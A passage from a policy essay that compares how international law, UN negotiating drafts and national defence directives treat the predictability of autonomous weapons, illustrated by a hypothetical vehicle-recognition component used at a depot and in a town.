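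Starr's work also supports one reason for looking beyond the error rate. Under what he called an individual value system, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. If soldiers stop every wrongly flagged vehicle, they make about 300 mistaken stops a month in the town, whether the errors fall at random or always on the same ten lorries. Multiplying probability by consequence gives both cases the same score, but under the individual value system, repeatedly stopping the same ten lorries is much worse.

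Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they exclude human performance as a standard for military AI. They reason that AI fails in ways that differ distinctly and unpredictably from human mistakes, so outperforming the average person is little evidence of safety. Di Francesco and colleagues, by contrast, want assessors to consider the risk of existing practice, which is never zero. At the depot, the existing practice might be shelling, which would endanger more civilians than the component does. A rule requiring the highest integrity level would forbid the component there but allow the shelling to continue. Once the army has established that it may attack the depot, comparing the component with shelling helps it choose a method, but the comparison cannot show that either method is safe enough.

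## What laws and defence policies require to be predictable

None of the main laws, negotiating texts and defence directives on military AI sets a numerical limit such as one wrong attack in five. They use words such as "sufficiently", "adequately" and "reliable", and others must decide what those words mean for a particular weapon. They also differ on what has to be predictable, which ranges from a program's performance in tests to harm that reaches civilians weeks after an attack.

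### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". They can't determine this without predicting what the weapon will do, although the article doesn't mention predictability.

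One rule reviewers apply prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an autonomous weapon passes only if soldiers can use it lawfully in all of its normal or expected circumstances. The result depends on which circumstances the army expects. The munition that attacks whatever the vehicle component flags should fail if the army lists both depots and towns as normal places to use it, because half of its attacks in a town hit civilian vehicles. It may pass if the army lists only depots, but that approval has the same weakness as Wallach's "task limits", because it protects people in the town only if commanders later keep the munition out of it.

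A review covers more than the vehicle component, whose data sheet addresses only part of what a strike depends on. The ICRC paper lists four requirements: a target profile that describes only military objectives, a sensor that detects the right features, software that responds to them reliably, and a munition that hits what it aims at. If each works 98% of the time and they fail independently, all four work about 92% of the time.

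Under Article 36, a state judges its own review and doesn't have to publish it or show its test results to another government. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 doesn't bind them, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. At UN talks in September 2026, Türkiye said that each state would conduct such reviews according to its own obligations. According to a United Nations transcript, it added that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Without the training data, an outsider would struggle to discover that a component had learned to recognise the wrong feature, such as mud.

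Software updates are a further problem because a review covers only the version reviewed. The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text*, from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), recommends a fresh review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets or its anticipated effects. Applying this recommendation requires knowing which changes are significant. Retraining could make the component much worse over snow without changing its overall error rate. Engineers might therefore discover that an update was significant only after testing it as thoroughly as a new product.

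### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC (2021) called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ban would apply to weapons designed in a way that makes their effects this unpredictable, which reviewers would reject outright. It would also apply to weapons used in a way that does so, which means the same weapon could be lawful for one commander and unlawful for another. For example, an officer who has counted the traffic on a road for a day and then closed it may be able to predict what a munition will hit there, while one who arrived that morning cannot.

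The ICRC accepts that every autonomous weapon has somewhat unpredictable effects, so without the word "sufficiently" the ban would cover the missile defences that navies already use. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC comes closer to a standard when it says the user must be able to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. It likens an attack without that knowledge to blind firing. Although lawyers are used to words like "reasonably", engineers can't write a test for them.

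Users must make this judgement when they activate the weapon, because no later human decision will correct it. In the ICRC's view, they must assess every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. They need to know how its sensors work, what its target profile contains, and how it may react to faults, tampering and decoys. The paper compares this with guided bombs. A pilot who doesn't know whether a bomb follows GPS or a laser can't tell whether false GPS signals or a smokescreen would send it off target. The campaign group Article 36 also asks users to have this practical understanding.

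In the ICRC's own example, sending an autonomous weapon against enemy troop carriers would count as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger it. The munition clearly fails this test in the town, where the component wrongly flags about ten civilian vehicles a day. At the depot, there is a 39% chance that it will attack at least one civilian vehicle. The example does not settle whether a 39% chance is high enough for a commander to "expect" such an attack, but a strict reading would forbid the munition there too.

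The ICRC has also become slightly more careful in its claims about opaque software. In 2021 it reasoned that if a weapon's functioning is opaque, neither its reviewers nor its users could reasonably determine whether it is lawful. They could not anticipate what would trigger a strike or explain afterwards why the weapon had struck a particular person, which a court would need to know. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC says only that opaque functioning "may" prevent people from understanding, predicting or explaining the output. The change matters for the vehicle component, because people can predict its error rate but cannot explain its flags. Read literally, the 2021 wording would rule out a munition that relied on the component. The later wording leaves room for Wood's view that soldiers need to know when a weapon works more than why it works.

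The ICRC argues that complex swarms may show behaviour that nobody designed, so people can know their performance only as probabilities tied to the conditions they anticipate. It doubts that a commander could reasonably foresee the effects of such a swarm, and concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Relying on probabilities does not in itself distinguish swarms from artillery, because a gunner also knows only the probabilities of where shells will land. The stronger point is that the probabilities hold only if conditions turn out as anticipated. Unlike shells, the members of a swarm might react to one another and to a bus, and no table of past results would cover every combination.

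Existing law already covers more than the weapon's own behaviour. It prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ICRC reads this as including indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if the attack causes it and the user could reasonably have foreseen it. If the munition hits an army lorry parked beside the substation that supplies a hospital's electricity, the officer should have considered harm to the hospital's patients as well as to the driver. The rule does not cover a neighbouring state's decision to mobilise, because that is not incidental harm to civilians. In 2021 the ICRC listed the danger of escalation among its concerns, but its proposed ban contains no separate test for it.

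### How "predictability" entered and left the UN text

The UN expert group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The UN General Assembly urged the parties to complete these elements "with a view to future negotiations". Over successive drafts, the predictability requirement became broader and then disappeared.

Two provisions of the December 2025 draft amount to a demand for predictability, although the word "predictable" does not occur in it. One prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The other recommends that states ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the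 number of attacks. Under these provisions, users must be able to predict the weapon's effects, and must do so for the particular occasion.

Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should also do three things before deployment: test the weapons, including in realistic simulations; train the operators; and take measures against automation bias. Together, the draft's provisions cover the weapon, its operators and the place of use, but not decision-makers who read a system's output, such as a minister looking at a chart of vehicle counts.

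According to UNODA's list of documents, a new version followed on 7 July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the version's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which applied to the weapons' "operation and functioning". (Traceability generally means being able to reconstruct afterwards how a system produced a result.) The ICRC singled out a provision requiring the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". This provision is close to the narrow definition, and the company could meet most of it for the vehicle component with good test results.

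According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the group widened the requirement in one revision by adding the weapons' effects, which had been omitted, so that both their operation and their effects would have to be predictable. He also removed the word "adequate" because delegations found it ambiguous. In the example of the munition over the town, the earlier wording concerns the component that wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, and the revised wording also concerns the attacks, half of which hit civilians.

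Even with "adequate" removed, a state that has to comply still needs to know how much predictability is enough. In another United Nations transcript, Singapore remarked that the United Arab Emirates and other delegations kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. Nobody seems to have given them a figure, and it is hard to see how one figure could apply to every weapon and every place.

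On 3 September the chair presented another revision. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, he acknowledged that some delegations did not think these terms were agreed concepts of humanitarian law or had a shared meaning. He kept the paragraph because many others considered it very important, and added wording to clarify the terms. He also made a small change to the duty of understanding. Since nobody can ensure that a person understands something, states would only have to ensure that it *can* be understood. A state could then meet this duty by giving the soldier with a week's training a readable manual, without testing whether the soldier understood it.

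The group adopted its final report on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not specify which state objected to which term. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the chair's account is consistent with its report. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, he did not mention predictability, but described measures based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

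A user needs to know less to understand an anticipated effect than to predict the actual one. An officer can understand that the munition is supposed to hit army lorries and still be wrong about what it will hit. Customary law still prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit, so the deletion did not make unpredictable weapons lawful. But the group gave up the only provision under which states would examine the weapon's own predictability before deploying it.

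The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the parties gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Any predictability requirement from this process will probably not come before 2028, and states may make it voluntary.

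### Whether existing law is enough

States on both sides of this dispute say they want legal clarity. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that the group should spell out the existing requirements of humanitarian law and the measures that help meet them. It expected any other approach to be subjective and to vary with each state's policies. Austria, by contrast, warned at the September preparatory meeting that without new rules, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

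Austria has the better evidence on this point, because lawyers already disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and so about when somebody must be able to predict its effects. But a new treaty would also cause disagreements if it relied on the word "sufficiently". The American objection to subjective terms therefore applies to the ICRC's proposed ban, though less to fixed limits on targets, area or duration.

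At the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia said that international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it had seen no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It expects these weapons to reduce harm, and wants each state to decide for itself how people control them. The ICRC had already responded to the claim that such weapons would do better than people. It wrote in 2021 that the right comparison is between people who choose their specific targets and people who use a weapon without doing so. This is a fair correction, but which of the two harms more civilians still depends on the weapon and the place, as the examples of the depot and the town show.

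Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, and it opposes using them as a step towards a treaty. The United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The ICRC argues that weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain are already unlawful because they are indiscriminate. Opponents of a new ban can reply that this makes it unnecessary, while supporters can reply that a state which accepts the rule loses nothing by writing it down. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria made a related point in its exchange with the United States, arguing that the duty in Additional Protocol I to call off attacks on targets that turn out to be civilian already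 links human control with predictability.

A treaty could give states a common answer to questions that each now answers alone. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and would forbid them to target people. A tank's legal status seldom changes between activation and strike, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by noon. Such a rule removes much of the need for prediction and doesn't rely on the word "sufficiently". The December 2025 draft contained a similar restriction, to "military objects". That restriction was gone by July, and the ICRC asked for a rule on military objectives by nature in its August paper.

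The ICRC also argues that states should act before armies come to depend on these weapons. States banned blinding lasers before armies had deployed them widely, while the ban on anti-personnel mines came only after decades of injuries. A sceptic could answer that nobody can write good rules for weapons before seeing how they behave.

Counts of supporting states vary. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules soon and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The ICRC cites a call by 163 states in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. This number is probably higher partly because an "instrument" need not be a treaty. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus,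 so a proposal for treaty negotiations by Brazil, Austria and five other countries failed despite wide support.

### Rules that armed forces set for themselves

While the talks continued, defence ministries wrote their own requirements. These tend to cover testing in more detail than the diplomatic texts do, but are less specific about what the tests should protect.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires testers to show that autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials review many such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some human-supervised defensive systems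 are exempt, and the deputy secretary may waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive is broader than a laboratory test because it covers the place of use and the enemy, but narrower than the law of armed conflict because "as anticipated" sets no limit on what anyone may anticipate. If the army anticipates ten wrong attacks a day in the town and ten occur, the munition has functioned as anticipated. The directive deals with this elsewhere by requiring commanders to follow the law of war and exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Kuntz's doubt about whether the department has the tools to predict accuracy is quite relevant here, since officials can approve only what testers can measure.

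Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, is a directive for the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. It implements the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, which require AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Systems must perform as expected within acceptable parameters, and the ministry must keep testing these parameters, particularly when a system learns or is used in a new context. Other principles require the relevant people to understand the system and its outputs, and the ministry to consider the system's effects on people throughout its life. Senior officers in each large part of the organisation are accountable for compliance.

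Moving the vehicle component from the depot to the town is a new context, so the British principles should lead to new tests. If the testers measure only the error rates, the component will pass again, because the rates are the same in both places. They will notice that the share of attacks on civilian vehicles has risen from 1% to 51% only if someone also applies the principle about effects on people. British policy thus contains both the narrow and the broad definition, but an official in a hurry could easily apply only the narrow one.

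NATO's six principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in October 2021, include reliability. Under this principle, AI applications have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and testing covers their safety and robustness within those cases. The principle does not require evidence that a system is predictable outside them. Another principle, governability, requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is a reasonable precaution for a component that counts vehicles, but it offers less protection with a munition that dives within seconds because, as Wiener warned, its operator may understand too late what it is doing. The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to carry them out.

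The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body initiated by the Dutch government, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report is near the socio-technical end of the range because it considers military AI together with the people and institutions around it, and its advice covers a system's whole life, starting with design. It has no legal force, so its influence depends on governments writing parts of it into rules like the American and British ones.

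The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires high-risk civilian systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in both throughout their life, which is very close to the definition of technical predictability. If a police force used the vehicle component for ordinary law enforcement, such as looking for stolen lorries, the exclusion would no longer apply. The software could then have to meet the Act's consistency requirement for police use, though the requirement would still not cover an army's use of the same software to select lorries for attack.

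### What each duty makes enforceable

The texts give different answers to the questions of what somebody must predict and who has to prove it.

| Text | What has to be predictable | To whom, and when | Who must show it | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Whether troops can use the weapon lawfully | Reviewers, before adoption | The state, to itself | Weapon in its expected uses |
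| ICRC's proposed ban | The weapon's effects | Reviewers beforehand, users at activation | States and commanders | Weapon, users and harm to civilians |
| UN draft, July 2026 | Identifying, selecting and engaging targets | States, before and during use | States | Mostly the weapon |
| UN final text, September 2026 | Nothing by name, but people must be able to understand anticipated effects | The people who use the weapon | States, voluntarily | Weapon in its place of use |
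| Directive 3000.09 | Functioning in realistic conditions | Commanders and operators, before fielding | Testers, to senior officials | Weapon, place and enemy |
| JSP 936 | Performance within set parameters | Relevant staff, throughout the system's life | Project teams, to senior officers | Component, with some broader duties |
| NATO principles | Performance in defined use cases | Allies, throughout the system's life | Each ally | Mostly the component |

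Narrow duties are easier to enforce because a breach shows up in the numbers. If the component really does wrongly flag 1% of civilian vehicles, it should flag about ten of the 990 in the town each day. A day with 20 or more wrong flags would happen by chance only about once in 300 days. The army could therefore take one such day to the company as strong evidence that the promised rate no longer holds. It could refuse payment, demand a repair or withdraw a certificate. (It would first have to find out which flags were wrong, which is easier if nobody has blown up the vehicles.)

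The same clause gives the army no claim if the component makes exactly ten wrong flags and the munition attacks all ten vehicles, because the company has kept its promise. A certificate based on that promise would be accurate, but the mayor of the town would learn nothing from it about the danger to its residents. A procurement officer can reduce the problem by writing the place and mix of vehicles into the contract, but few suppliers would guarantee how many civilians will drive past next month.

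Broad duties apply to the officer who chose the town, the official who shortened the training course and the minister who asked for quick results, but they are harder to verify because a single outcome proves little. Suppose a commander estimates a 10% chance that an attack will hit a civilian vehicle, and it does. Even if the estimate was right, this would happen in one attack out of ten. If the real risk was 20%, investigators would need about 70 comparable attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while keeping the risk of blaming a commander whose estimate was right to 5%. Hardly any commander will launch that many comparable attacks, and waiting for the results would put more civilians at risk.

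Lawyers avoid this problem by judging what the commander did beforehand. According to the ICRC paper, commanders must do everything feasible to gather timely information, up to the launch and where possible during the attack. An investigator can ask whether the officer knew how many civilian vehicles use the road, whether anyone had tested the component in similar streets, and whether the munition's time limit matched the age of the intelligence. If the army keeps records, the investigator can answer these questions from them without having to prove that the forecast was right.

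Relying on such records is also a weakness, since the army that made the mistake usually holds them. An independent laboratory can, at least in principle, certify a component. But an outside body would need target lists, orders and surveillance images to check whether a commander could foresee an attack's effects. States refuse to share even much less than that, as Türkiye's statement shows.

Whether the special rules apply depends on how a text defines an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's 2025 paper leaves out tools that only support human decisions. If a soldier has to approve every flag before the munition attacks, a ministry could claim that it has no autonomous weapon, even though the hurried soldier lets through 6.9 of the 9.9 wrong flags. The UN group partly closed this gap. Before the final text was adopted, its chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do. A munition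 that can attack without the soldier's approval therefore counts as autonomous even when a soldier is watching. But if the engineers build it so that it can't attack without approval, it falls outside the text, and only the general law of armed conflict applies, even though the soldier has just half a minute to decide.
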